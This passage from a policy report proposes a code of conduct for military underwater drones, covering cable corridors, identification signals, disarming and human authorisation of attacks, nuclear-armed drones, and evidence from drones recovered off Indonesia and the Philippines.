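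A notice about a lost drone would reveal that a navy had been operating in the area, and might start a race to collect the drone. If the drone was well away from shipping, the code could give the owner a short time to recover it before the notice went out. But explosives on board would justify an immediate warning, even though it would also reveal that the drone was armed.

#### Interference with sensors

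Near the seabed, a drone relies on sonar to measure its speed and avoid obstacles. On the surface, it may use satellite signals and cameras. Another vessel can drown out the sonar by transmitting loudly at the same frequency, send false satellite signals, or point a laser at the camera.

The nearest precedent is from early 2020, when a Chinese warship aimed a laser at an American P-8 patrol aircraft about 380 miles west of Guam. US naval authorities called this a violation of the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), according to Koh. The code gave them an agreed standard to cite, but it could not make China accept the complaint. Proving a violation under water would be harder, because ordinary sonar can accidentally disrupt a drone's signals.

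The code could reserve a few narrow frequency bands for navigation and ask ships not to jam them. A list of military frequencies would help an enemy in wartime, so the bands should be ones that commercial equipment already uses. States would then give up little secrecy but some freedom of action. A coastal state that found a foreign drone near its naval base could not jam those bands, though jamming is one of the few ways to stop a drone without destroying or seizing it. The state would probably insist on an exception for its territorial sea.

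#### A contact point

The desk would need the authority to confirm that a drone belonged to its navy and to relay a recall order if the drone could be reached. Civilian authorities already ask for something similar. According to the National Law Review, the US Coast Guard asks operators of uncrewed craft, in guidance from June 2026, to provide a point of contact and advance notice of their activities.

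Navies would worry that a rival could map their operations by calling the desk every day, if it had to say whether any drone was in a given area. The desk could instead answer only when the caller supplied a drone's identification code, and otherwise take a message. Erästö and colleagues note that China had hotlines with Japan and Southeast Asian states in 2024 but no naval one with the United States, although the two countries were discussing links between military commands. They also recommend using hotlines routinely in peacetime. A desk that handles a lost glider every few months is more likely to answer in a crisis.

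### Seabed cables and pipelines

Some subsea cables carry electricity, and others carry more than 95 per cent of the data traffic that crosses the ocean. A drone inspects a cable by following it a few metres above the seabed and recording its position and any damage. A drone preparing for sabotage could do the same, since a saboteur also needs to know where the cable lies and which parts are exposed. An observer may be able to tell the two apart only if the drone leaves something behind or returns to cut the cable.

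Much underwater infrastructure lies outside territorial waters, where it is unclear who is responsible for protecting it and governments have few legal tools against offenders, according to Teo and Chan's *Shangri-La Dialogue Shows How International Cooperation is Going Back to Basics* (2026). On 30 May 2026, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence meeting in Singapore, 17 countries endorsed the *Guiding Principles for Underwater Infrastructure Defence Exchanges (GUIDE)*, published by Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF, 2026).

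#### The 17-state principles

The states that endorsed GUIDE recognise cables and pipelines as critical infrastructure. They agree to respect coastal states' rights and other states' freedom to navigate and lay cables. Civilian agencies and companies keep the main responsibility for security, and armed forces support them. The states also express interest in sharing information, holding workshops and exchanging contact points for incidents. All of this is voluntary, and joining creates no legal or financial obligation.

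GUIDE sets no rules for drones near a cable, such as a minimum distance, a requirement to give notice of surveys or a procedure for questioning the owner of a suspicious drone. It suggests armed forces could contribute uncrewed underwater craft to surveillance. If they did, more drones would patrol near cables and could alarm neighbouring states that did not know whose they were.

MINDEF's *17 Countries Launch GUIDE Framework for Cross-Regional Defence Cooperation* (2026) lists nine European members (Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and the three Baltic states), five from Southeast Asia (Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Brunei and the Philippines), and Australia, New Zealand and Qatar. Of the ten drone-operating states surveyed at the start, only Australia, Britain and France have joined. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *New Framework to Protect Critical Underwater Infrastructure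 Launched at the Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) points out that the United States and China, which it credits with the largest cable networks and the most advanced maritime surveillance, are absent. Japan, India and South Korea did not join either.

Other states can join GUIDE later, and its commitments are so light that the large powers could probably join without changing how they operate. Its contact points may be its most useful feature for a drone code. But for these to help, the states most likely to suspect each other's drones would have to exchange contact points, and many of those states are currently outside the group.

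#### A rule for drones near cables

A drone code could distinguish between crossing a cable and following it. It could set a corridor extending 500 metres on each side of a charted civilian cable or pipeline. At 5 knots, a drone crossing at right angles would leave the corridor in about six and a half minutes, while one following the cable for 50 kilometres would stay inside for more than five hours. Drones would be free to cross, but not to stop, settle on the seabed or leave an object in the corridor. A navy that wanted to follow another country's cable would first have to notify the cable's operator and the contact point of the country where the cable comes ashore.

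Navigation error is an obvious objection, because a drone several miles off course cannot reliably avoid a corridor one kilometre wide. The problem is smaller close to the seabed, where Doppler sonar keeps the error down. Drones higher in the water are more likely to stray over a cable, but they are too far above it to do much damage. The rule could therefore apply only to drones within, say, 50 metres of the seabed, which would still cover most drones in shallow seas.

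Advance notice would not stop a saboteur, who could describe the mission as an inspection, but it would put a name and a date on record before anything happened. The rule would be harder on navies that study foreign cables in secret, since they would have to give up these surveys or break the code. Some see cutting cables as a future task for their largest drones and would not want to reveal their preparations. The rule would also have to exclude military cables that navies leave off public charts, because protecting them would require revealing where they are.

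### One encounter from detection to resolution

Suppose a navy sends a drone to measure temperature and salinity in another country's exclusive economic zone. Its planned route runs 3 nautical miles from a data cable, but a current has pushed it off course. It reports every 12 hours and last did so at 1 a.m. At 2 a.m. a patrol ship from the coastal state detects it just above the seabed, moving slowly along the cable.

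#### Without the rules

The patrol ship calls by radio and gets no answer. The cable company says it has no survey under way. The captain can watch the drone, which might give a saboteur time to work, or try to catch it, which might mean taking another state's property. The captain decides to watch, but the ship loses contact with the drone an hour later.

Two days later the cable fails because a merchant ship has dragged its anchor across it. The coastal state has a recording of an unidentified drone at the cable and no other suspect, so it accuses its neighbour of sabotage. The neighbour checks the drone's log, which puts it 3 miles from the cable, and sincerely denies the charge. A repair ship eventually finds anchor marks on the seabed. By then both governments have taken public positions, and some people in the coastal state will continue to blame the drone.

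#### With the rules

The patrol ship moves to within a kilometre of the drone and sends the standard signal. Within a few seconds the drone replies with its owner's code. The ship then sends a second signal warning that the drone is in a cable corridor. The drone's software checks the warning against its chart. It estimates that the drone is 3 miles from the cable, but that estimate could be off by 4 miles, so the warning is plausible. Without this check, a rival could use the signal to drive drones out of any waters it chose.

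The drone turns away from the cable and travels 2.5 nautical miles in half an hour. It then surfaces, obtains a satellite fix and reports to its owner. Meanwhile, the coastal state has called the owner's contact point and supplied the code. At first the contact point can confirm only that the drone belongs to its navy. At about 3 a.m., after receiving the drone's report, the contact point calls back to explain that the drone had strayed and has left the corridor. The cable company tests the line and finds no fault.

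When the cable fails two days later, the coastal state knows whose drone was there and that the cable still worked after the drone left. The drone could have left a device behind, so the state may still want to inspect the seabed. But it has a reason to check the movements of merchant ships before accusing its neighbour.

The drone's owner has given up some secrecy for this. The coastal state now knows that the neighbour's navy was measuring the water there and has some idea of how far its drones can drift. A navy might accept that on a routine survey, but on a covert mission it would have switched the transponder off, and the patrol ship's captain would again be watching a silent drone beside a cable. With a code in place, the captain could also conclude that either the drone had a fault, or its owner had not joined the code or was not following it.

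## Limits on weapons and human authorisation

If an armed underwater drone loses contact with its operators, its weapon may stay live for hours while nobody can switch it off. A similar problem arose in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when mines broke loose, drifted into shipping lanes and kept killing Chinese fishermen and sailors after the fighting ended. Governments responded in 1907 with the eighth Hague Convention, which regulates sea mines and torpedoes that are no longer under their owners' control. The convention is still in force and is the oldest precedent for a rule on what drones must do when they lose contact.

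### The 1907 rules on loose weapons

The convention covers contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and torpedoes. A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks free. A mine laid without a mooring must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed. Navies must also take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. If they can no longer watch a danger zone, they must announce it as soon as military needs allow, and they must clear their mines after the war.

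Applied literally, the one-hour rule would disarm almost any drone on a long trip, since a drone might report only twice a day. The rule on moored mines is a better model. A moored mine can stay armed for months without contact because it remains where the navy put it, but it must disarm when it starts to drift. Similarly, an armed drone would have to disarm when its estimated navigation error passed a set limit, even if its link was working. Undetected currents can make that estimate wrong, so the rule would also need a fixed time limit.

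The convention's record is poor. Navies on both sides mined huge areas in the two world wars. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, drifting mines reached the Turkish and Romanian coasts, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. The convention applies only if every state in the war has joined, and Russia never signed it. It does not mention modern mines that react to sound, magnetism or pressure, although many lawyers extend its rules to them.

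The duty to warn has fared better. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had breached the humanitarian principles underlying the convention by mining Nicaraguan waters without warning ships.

### Torpedo, mine or vessel

An armed underwater drone shares features with three older things, and different rules follow from each:

| Label | When it fits | What follows |
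|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | The drone runs at a target and does not come back | The commander who launches it answers for the attack; it must become harmless after a miss |
| Mine | The drone waits, armed, for a target to approach | The owner must protect and warn shipping, and clear the weapon after the war |
| Vessel | The drone carries weapons and returns | It may claim immunity in peacetime, but only a warship may attack in war |

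On a single mission, a drone might leave harbour like a vessel, lie on the seabed for two weeks like a mine, and then ram a ship like a torpedo, so it could fit all three categories. Its owner would gain by calling it a vessel in peacetime, when immunity protects it, and a weapon in wartime, when a vessel that is not a warship has no right to attack. The drafters of a code could avoid arguments over classification by tying duties to what the drone is doing. The duties that apply to mines would then cover any drone that waits while armed, whatever its owner calls it.

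Navies have used weapons that combine a mine and a torpedo before. The US Navy had one called CAPTOR from 1979, which it classed as a mine. It was a capsule moored in deep water that listened for a submarine and released a torpedo at it.

Torpedoes are also becoming more like drones. In October 2026 North Korea tested one that it said used AI to detect and home in on targets, and an analyst quoted in Yeni Şafak's *North Korea tests AI-assisted torpedo system* thought AI might help it tell ships from decoys. North Korea tested a new high-speed torpedo again in November and plans to deploy it in early 2027, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea tests new torpedo, eyes early 2027 deployment* (2026). The evidence for both weapons comes from state media. Homing torpedoes have used simpler electronics to distinguish ships from decoys for decades, so running time would separate torpedoes from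 drones better than the use of AI would. A torpedo that travels 20 nautical miles at 40 knots runs for half an hour, so a code could exempt weapons that run for less than, say, two hours.

Drones that lay mines, as Australia's Ghost Shark will, can place them only as accurately as they navigate. If a drone was meant to mine a square with 2-mile sides but was up to 8.6 miles off course in an unknown direction, its owner would have to warn ships away from more than 230 square nautical miles instead of 4. Clearing the mines after the war would take correspondingly longer. A code could reasonably require a drone to fix its position shortly before laying its first mine.

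### The Seabed Treaty

The 1971 Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. It also bans structures built to store, test or launch them there. More than 90 states have joined, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and India, though not France.

The Seabed Treaty does not cover most of what matters for a drone code. It does not restrict conventional weapons, so a navy may leave ordinary torpedoes in a capsule on the ocean floor. It applies to weapons placed on the bottom, not to weapons moving through the water above it. The United States explained at the time that it would treat a craft able to navigate above the seabed like any other ship, even when it was resting on the bottom. On that reading, such a drone could carry nuclear weapons and sit on the ocean floor for a month without violating the treaty,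 but a nuclear-armed vehicle that could only crawl along the seabed would violate it.

The treaty has held partly because it required the superpowers to give up little. They already had submarines, which can hide and move, and had no strong reason to leave missiles in fixed positions that a rival could find.

### The attack at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that underwater drones called Sub Sea Baby had struck a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk. It identified the target as an improved Kilo-class boat armed with Kalibr cruise missiles, which Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. The SBU said the boat had suffered critical damage and was out of action, and published a video of a large explosion beside the pier.

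Russia's Black Sea Fleet replied that the attack had failed and damaged no ship or submarine. Russian footage showed a submarine afloat at its berth, while commercial satellite pictures showed damage to the pier close to the submarine's stern. There was clearly an explosion, but it is not established that it damaged the submarine. A blast near the stern could have wrecked the propeller or rudder without visible damage above the waterline, and neither government has let an outsider inspect the submarine.

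The legality of the attack is clearer than the damage it caused. The two states were at war, an enemy submarine is a lawful target, and Ukrainian officers could choose this one before launch. Ukraine has not explained how the drone navigated to the submarine or whether somebody steered it at the end, so the attack is weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

Ukraine's use of a one-way drone at Novorossiysk is evidence of what states will refuse to give up. Ukraine has few large warships, and the drone let it threaten a fleet that had moved to the port for safety. It would not sign a code that banned such weapons. It could more easily accept the 1907 rule that torpedoes must become harmless if they miss, because Novorossiysk is also a busy commercial port and a drone that missed could have drifted into a tanker.

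### The talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's rules on mines apply on land and exclude anti-ship mines at sea. Expert meetings began in 2014, and the parties set up a formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to draft the elements of an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

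#### What the experts drafted

Several measures in the group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would suit an underwater drone. States would limit the types of target a weapon could attack, where and for how long it could operate, and how many attacks it could make on its own. The weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human involvement, for example by learning during the mission. States would ensure they could deactivate it in time, or build in a mechanism to destroy or disable it. A drone that nobody could contact would satisfy that last measure if it disarmed itself, as the 1907 convention requires of a mine that has broken loose.

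The group adopted a weaker report by consensus in September 2026. Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version dropped references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability and reliability. Dropping predictability and reliability is a loss for a drone code, because a foreign captain depends on a drone behaving predictably.

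The chair had also removed a paragraph on not making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, the chair did so because some delegations thought "shall" implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties they already had. The drafters of a voluntary naval code would face the same choice of verb in almost every sentence.

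The report kept a working definition that covers any system that can find, choose and attack a target by itself and cause deaths by doing so, as quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026). Lundgren and Wood object that it is too broad, because a weapon aimed only at equipment may still kill people. They add that the common definitions even include landmines. By the same logic, those definitions would include most sea mines.

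In a United Nations transcript, the chair distinguishes between a specific group of targets that planners have chosen and a class of targets from which the weapon selects. The definition would probably not cover Ukraine's drone, which was sent against one submarine at its berth, but it would cover a drone programmed to attack any submarine in a strait.

#### Who supported what

By September, 76 states wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any one state can block negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that when the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to letting the European Union and campaign groups take part, which blocked the agenda for the day.

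The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* describes three proposals. The conference chair wanted two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States offered five years of talks towards a non-binding text. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating first and leaving the legal status open.

The conference ended on 21 November with an outcome close to the European position. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

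Governments have also worked on military AI alongside the Geneva talks. In November 2023 the United States issued a voluntary Political Declaration on military AI. One of its measures is that states endorsing it should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. In February 2026 governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible military AI. The summit's declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, but most of the governments present did not sign it.

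| Text | Date | Support | Refusals and abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration | November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | China, Russia, India and Iran outside |
| General Assembly resolution | December 2023 | 152 | 4 against, 11 abstained |
| General Assembly resolution | December 2024 | 166 | 3 against, 15 abstained |
| General Assembly resolution | December 2025 | 164 | 6 against, 7 abstained |
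| A Coruña declaration | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states present | United States and China declined |
| Resolution in the Assembly's First Committee | October 2026 | 163 | 5 against, 9 abstained |
| CCW mandate | November 2026 | Consensus | Legal status left open |

The 2026 vote is not quite comparable with the others, because the full Assembly votes again after its committee and more states may vote then. In 2024, 161 states voted yes in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and five more did so in the plenary.

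The overall vote totals have barely changed since 2024, but the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions, voted against the next two. In October 2026 Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined it in voting no, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Although China and Iran both abstained, Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, lists them among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one.

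Even opponents of a treaty accept some form of human control. Russia told a preparatory meeting that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The argument over underwater drones is therefore about when a person has to exercise that control.

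### Can a person authorise an attack before launch?

Turkey gave the expert group the most useful answer for drones. It said that human control need not be constant or direct, and that a weapon may perform functions within limits a person authorised earlier. Navies that expect to lose contact with their drones will take much the same view. The US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also compatible with this view.

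How much such an authorisation can cover depends on how long before the weapon fires it was given. The gap is minutes for a torpedo but may be months for a mine, which is why the law also requires warnings and clearance for mines. A drone travelling 200 nautical miles to its patrol area at 10 knots would take 20 hours, in which time a merchant ship at 15 knots would cover 300 nautical miles. The officer who studied the traffic before launch would therefore know almost nothing about the ships the drone will meet.

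The risk of a mistake also grows the longer the drone operates. Suppose it detects the sound of 40 vessels a day and wrongly classifies one harmless contact in 1,000 as an enemy. The chance of at least one such error is about 4 per cent over a day and about 70 per cent over 30 days. These figures are invented, and real errors would cluster, since a trawler misclassified once will probably be misclassified again. But the calculation shows why a limit on duration does more good than a general promise of human judgement.

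There is a reasonable argument that underwater weapons need less supervision than those on land, because few civilians travel under water and a large metal object moving at a depth of 100 metres is very likely to be a submarine. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly would not cover most anti-submarine weapons. The weakness of this argument is that about 40 states operate submarines, and in most wars nearly all of them would be neutral. A drone programmed to attack any submarine near Taiwan might sink an Indian or Vietnamese one, or one from its own side.

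Authorisation before launch is adequate when an officer has chosen a fixed military target and the attack will follow within hours or a few days. It can also work for a class of targets in a small area, if neutral craft have been warned away and the authority soon expires. Authorising a drone to patrol open water for a month and attack whatever matches a sonar profile goes too far, because the officer would be approving a recognition program instead of a specific attack.

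A weapons clause could read:

1. In peacetime, a drone does not use force unless a person orders it to after launch.
2. In armed conflict, a named officer may authorise an attack before launch. The order states the target or type of target, the area and the time at which the authority ends.
3. The drone disarms when the time is up, when its navigation error could have taken it outside the area, or when it receives a recall.
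4. A drone that misses its target, is disabled or runs out of power becomes harmless. It does not explode to prevent capture.

The first paragraph is easier to comply with than it looks, because an order to arm can be very short and a drone waiting near the surface could receive it by very-low-frequency radio. If an enemy jams the signal, the drone stays unarmed. Under a rule that relied on recalling drones already free to attack, jamming would leave them armed. The drawback for navies is that drones lying deep on the first day of a war could do nothing until they came up to receive the order, and planners who count on a quick response may find that delay unacceptable.

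An expiry time also limits the harm after a ceasefire. If authority lasts 72 hours, no drone can attack more than three days after its last order. Navies could set their own period and keep it secret, which should make the second paragraph easier to accept. The ban on explosive self-destruction would be harder to accept, since owners want to keep their technology from a rival. They could still erase the drone's memory or flood its hull without killing a coastguard crew trying to lift it out of the water.

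### Neutral states and cables in wartime

The ICRC and six states, including China and France, launched the Global IHL Initiative in 2024. In 2026 the initiative published *Naval warfare*, guidance from a group co-chaired by Egypt, Indonesia and the ICRC. The guidance sets out good practice under existing humanitarian law and creates no new obligations.

Under this guidance, merchant ships are civilian, and a navy may attack one only while it qualifies as a military target. A freighter carrying ammunition may be a target until it unloads, but a drone listening to its engine would not detect the change. The guidance also recommends robust surveillance and authorisation before attacks, including checks on the target and an estimate of the harm to civilians. A drone alone at sea can do little of this, so an order authorising it to sink merchant ships would be very hard to justify.

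Sinking a ship creates a further duty to take all possible measures to rescue survivors. A drone cannot take anyone on board. Submarines have always had the same difficulty, and the word "possible" gives both some latitude. A drone could at least surface afterwards and broadcast the survivors' position, unless that would expose it to attack.

The guidance stresses respect for neutral states, especially island and coastal ones, whose waters lie across many naval routes. Belligerents may not fight in a neutral country's territorial sea, so an armed drone that could drift 8.6 miles off course should stay at least that far outside the boundary, and preferably farther. Under the law of neutrality, neutral states are expected to treat both sides equally and to detain warships that overstay. If a neutral state recovered an armed drone, handing it back within 14 days might count as helping one side,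 so the rule on returning drones should let neutrals keep them until the war is over.

Cables and pipelines also have civilian protection, which they lose only if they make an effective contribution to military action and destroying them offers a definite advantage. Navies have long used this kind of exception. In 1898 the United States cut a British-owned telegraph cable between Manila and Hong Kong during its war with Spain, and an arbitration tribunal later refused the company compensation. Cutting a modern data cable would do far more harm to neutrals, because many countries may share it.

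Navies do not need to let drones decide which undersea cables to cut, because they know roughly where most cables lie and cables do not move. A senior officer can decide whether a particular cable is a lawful target, weigh the effect on neutral users and name the cable in the order. A code could ban drones from cutting any cable that a person had not specifically selected, with almost no loss of military capability.

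Lawyers may soon settle some of the remaining questions. The UK government reports that experts are revising the San Remo Manual, the 1994 restatement of the law of naval war that many navies use. The institute behind the manual, the IIHL, has also held a discussion on the status of uncrewed vessels and on seabed infrastructure as a target. Like a diplomatic declaration, the revised manual will not be binding, but naval lawyers are more likely to consult it.

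### Nuclear-armed drones

Russia's Poseidon drone, which Russia says can carry a nuclear warhead, is about 20 metres long, runs on a small reactor and is meant to cross an ocean. President Putin announced in October 2025 that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run. North Korea said in April 2023 that Haeil-2, its own design for a nuclear-armed drone, had travelled a simulated 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours before a test warhead exploded. Its average speed would have been roughly 7.6 knots, which is believable for a battery-powered drone. South Korea's military has suggested that North Korea exaggerates Haeil's abilities, and nobody outside North Korea has shown that it carries a working nuclear weapon.

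The main argument for banning nuclear-armed drones is that they travel slowly. Even at 60 knots, Russia's Poseidon would need nearly three days to cover 4,000 nautical miles. Governments might agree to stop fighting in that time and then be unable to recall the weapon. Russia has not said whether Poseidon can be recalled. Nuclear-armed drones would also make ordinary ones more dangerous, because a navy that detected a large, unidentified drone near a major port would have to consider that it might be carrying a nuclear weapon. A nuclear explosion in a harbour would contaminate the city and its coast.

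Russia would answer that Poseidon makes nuclear war less likely. It presents the weapon as insurance against American missile defences, since a drone travels under them. A weapon that takes days to arrive is also useless for a surprise strike on missile silos. Russia could add that its rivals' submarines each carry dozens of warheads on patrol, so a ban on drones alone would single out a system that only Russia and North Korea claim to have.

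No current treaty limits these weapons. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic forces, did not count Poseidon and expired in February 2026. Commitments to human control have been inconsistent. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people should decide on any use of nuclear weapons. But the final text of the 2023 Political Declaration left out a similar sentence that had appeared in the first draft, and the United States and Russia later opposed a UN resolution that called for such control, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

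A full ban on nuclear-armed drones would probably keep Russia out of the code. Russia might accept a narrower pledge not to send a nuclear weapon to sea without a crew nearby unless the country's leaders had ordered its use. Russia plans to carry Poseidon, its nuclear-armed drone, on crewed submarines, so it would give up nothing it is known to want. Although the pledge would not protect ports in a nuclear war, it would rule out nuclear-armed drones patrolling alone in peacetime, when a flat battery or a fishing net could start a crisis.

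### Trailing missile submarines

Six states have submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India. These submarines are valued because, while hidden, they can survive a first strike and retaliate. The case for banning drones from following them is that a government that thought a rival had a drone behind every one of its missile submarines might fear losing them all at once, and in a crisis it might fire early. Crewed submarines have trailed one another since the Cold War, but they are expensive and few, and cheap drones could make trailing routine.

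Drones are some way from being able to follow a submarine throughout a patrol. A drone with a range of 2,000 kilometres at 5 knots could run for about nine days. Following a quiet submarine at that speed through a 70-day patrol would take about eight such drones in succession, and each would have to find the submarine before the previous one ran out of power. Going faster would shorten the drone's range, because drag makes the energy needed for each kilometre rise roughly with the square of speed. At 10 knots it could travel only about 500 kilometres, which would take 27 hours. The submarine could also speed up to 20 knots for an hour and open a gap of at least 10 nautical miles, even if the drone followed at 10 knots. But it would make more noise while doing so, and a line of waiting drones might detect it again.

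Navies would strongly object to a ban on trailing ballistic missile submarines, even if trailing became easy. To comply, a drone would first have to get close to submarines and record them to work out which ones carry ballistic missiles. The ban would also protect some states more than others. During the 1980s the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines near their bases, and it resisted proposals for areas where they would be safe. It would probably resist again, since drones could help it track China's growing fleet.

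A rule on where drones may wait would be easier to follow than a rule on trailing submarines. Trailing usually begins when a submarine leaves its base, because the base's location is public and rivals know to look there. States could agree to keep drones from waiting within, say, 50 nautical miles of a few listed ports. Britain and France would gain most, as each usually has only one missile submarine on patrol. The United States would have little reason to agree, because it would lose its best chance of detecting Chinese submarines off Hainan, while China would give up watching American bases, which it has much more trouble reaching.

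## Checking compliance and identifying the operator

A rule against drones waiting near another country's submarine base would restrain a navy only if somebody could find a drone there and identify its operator. Foreign governments have so far done this mainly when a drone broke down, drifted and was found by fishermen.

### What another state can observe

CNAS advises negotiators to concentrate on things other states can check, because rivals who distrust each other will suspect violations of any other rule, whether or not they occur. Its 2024 list of verifiable items was meant for aircraft and surface craft as well as submerged ones. Most of the items become hard or impossible to observe once a drone dives:

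| Item CNAS considers verifiable | Drone on the surface | Drone submerged |
|---|---|---|
| Markings and lights | Visible from a nearby boat | Visible only to a camera a few metres away |
| Position and movement | Eyes, cameras and radar can follow it | Only sonar can, if a sensor is close enough |
| Weapons | Visible if they are outside the hull | Hidden |
| Conduct towards other craft | Witnesses can film it | A sonar recording may show the drone's track |
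| Broadcasts | Others can compare a radio report with radar | Sound only, if the owner leaves the transponder on |

Other things are difficult to check even in the open. CNAS's list of these includes whether software or a person is steering, what the drone will do if attacked, how many drones are in an area and whether one carries a nuclear weapon. The list also includes ownership, because manufacturers sell the same model to several countries. A company may also operate a drone for a navy, as Saildrone has done with surface drones for the US Navy in the Gulf.

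A rival can learn some of a drone's programmed rules by approaching it and watching how it reacts. But a navy that saw a drone turn away ten times could not be sure it would do so on its next trip, because the owner could load different instructions beforehand.

A different weakness of transponder codes is that any drone could send another state's code. To prevent this, a ship could transmit a random number, and the drone could reply with a digital signature that only its owner's equipment can produce. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so it would take about half a second to send at 1 kilobit per second. However, a drone that stayed silent would remain anonymous.

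### Listening for a drone

A three-bladed propeller turning 300 times a minute produces a beat of 15 cycles per second. Navies compare such sounds with recordings of known ships and submarines, and they could build a similar library for drones. At best, a match would usually identify the model. A recording of a REMUS could not by itself distinguish an American drone from a Croatian one. Gliders are even harder to identify, because they have no propeller and run their pumps only briefly.

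Baker points out that knowing who is at sea depends heavily on signals vessels choose to send, and that many drones are small or quiet enough to escape radar and sonar. A state can also use a proxy, such as a private company, to operate a drone. Investigators would then have to identify the drone and also prove a link between the proxy and the government.

Even well-equipped countries want better ways to detect drones near their own ports. *US and UK teaming up to destroy underwater drones* (Peck, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system that the United States and Britain could use to find and stop underwater drones. The unit called current solutions "fragmented, expensive, and limited in number". A buyer has a reason to stress the shortcomings of existing equipment, but the request is still good evidence that no dependable system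 is in wide use.

The open coast is much harder to cover with acoustic sensors than a port. If a sensor could detect a small drone 1 kilometre away, one sensor would cover a harbour entrance 2 kilometres wide. A 100-kilometre stretch of maritime boundary would need 50 sensors, and noise from passing ships could still drown out the drone. Listening is therefore most useful at ports and in narrow straits.

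### Devices found off Indonesia

*Underwater gliders found in Indonesian Waters* (Wong) reports that Indonesian fishermen found three similar gliders, in March 2019, January 2020 and December 2020. The third, which was black and about 2 metres long, was found near Selayar Island. The navy's chief of staff, Yudo Margono, said it had no markings but that he hoped its satellite-navigation equipment would help trace it (Radio Free Asia's *Indonesian Navy Probes 'Sea Glider' Drone Found in National Waters*). He also referred the find to the foreign ministry so that it could contact countries known to use such gliders, but none had claimed the glider, according to VOI's *Regarding The Findings Of Missile-Like Underwater Drones In South Sulawesi Waters*.

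RUSI's *Underwater Drone Incidents Point to China's Expanding Intelligence Gathering* identified the glider as a Sea Wing, a Chinese model with a distinctive shape. The Maritime Executive's *Fisherman Catches Underwater Drone With Chinese Characteristics* noted that the black hull suggested a military user to some observers, because almost all civilian drones have bright paint. Paint is weak evidence, though, because anyone can change it. Indonesian military analyst Connie Rahakundini Bakrie warned that the country that made the glider might not be the one that used it.

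In April 2026 a fisherman found a torpedo-shaped object 3.7 metres long about 10 kilometres from Gili Trawangan, near the Lombok Strait (The Jakarta Post, *Navy probes torpedo-like object found in West Nusa Tenggara*, 2026). Sutton's *Chinese Moored Underwater Sensor* identified it as part of a measuring station developed by China's 710 Research Institute, which works on underwater attack and defence. The device floats 80 to 300 metres down on a line anchored to the seabed, and releases small buoys that send its data by satellite. Some of the buoys seemed to be missing, so it had probably been transmitting. Many reports called it a drone, but it could not travel under its own power, so a code that covered only drones would not have applied to it.

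*When the Sea Goes Dark* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026) reasonably argues that somebody must have placed an anchored device deliberately, but the sensor had presumably broken loose before the fisherman found it, so the find does not establish where it had been moored. *Indonesia Discovered a Subsea Spy Drone. Is it Legally a Ship?* (Liliansa, 2026) adds that nobody had published the exact coordinates of the find or established whether a state was responsible. The hull carried the logo of a state-owned Chinese shipbuilder, but such a company can sell to scientists as well as to the navy. The Chinese government said there was no need for "excessive interpretation or suspicion", according to OODA Loop's *Device found near Bali and Lombok identified as Chinese undersea monitoring system*.

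### Five drones found off the Philippines

Philippine investigators published more evidence, much of it from inside the hulls. The authorities recovered five drones between July 2022 and December 2024, from northern Luzon to Mindanao. *Drones found in PH waters 2022-2024 possibly from China* (Nepomuceno, 2025) reports the navy's findings on three of them. The second drone recovered was too badly damaged to yield data, and analysts were still examining the fifth.

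| Clue | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite transceiver with a serial number linked to HWA Create, a Beijing company | Chinese equipment | Who bought it |
| China Telecom SIM card, last in contact in mainland China | Somebody used the card in China | Who, and whether the drone had already been to sea |
| Battery marked with a Chinese electronics company's name | Chinese parts | Who assembled the drone |
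| Defaced chips | An effort to prevent copying or hide the source | Who defaced them |
| Data on depth, salinity, temperature and sound | Surveys of the water and seabed | Whether the purpose was naval, scientific or commercial |

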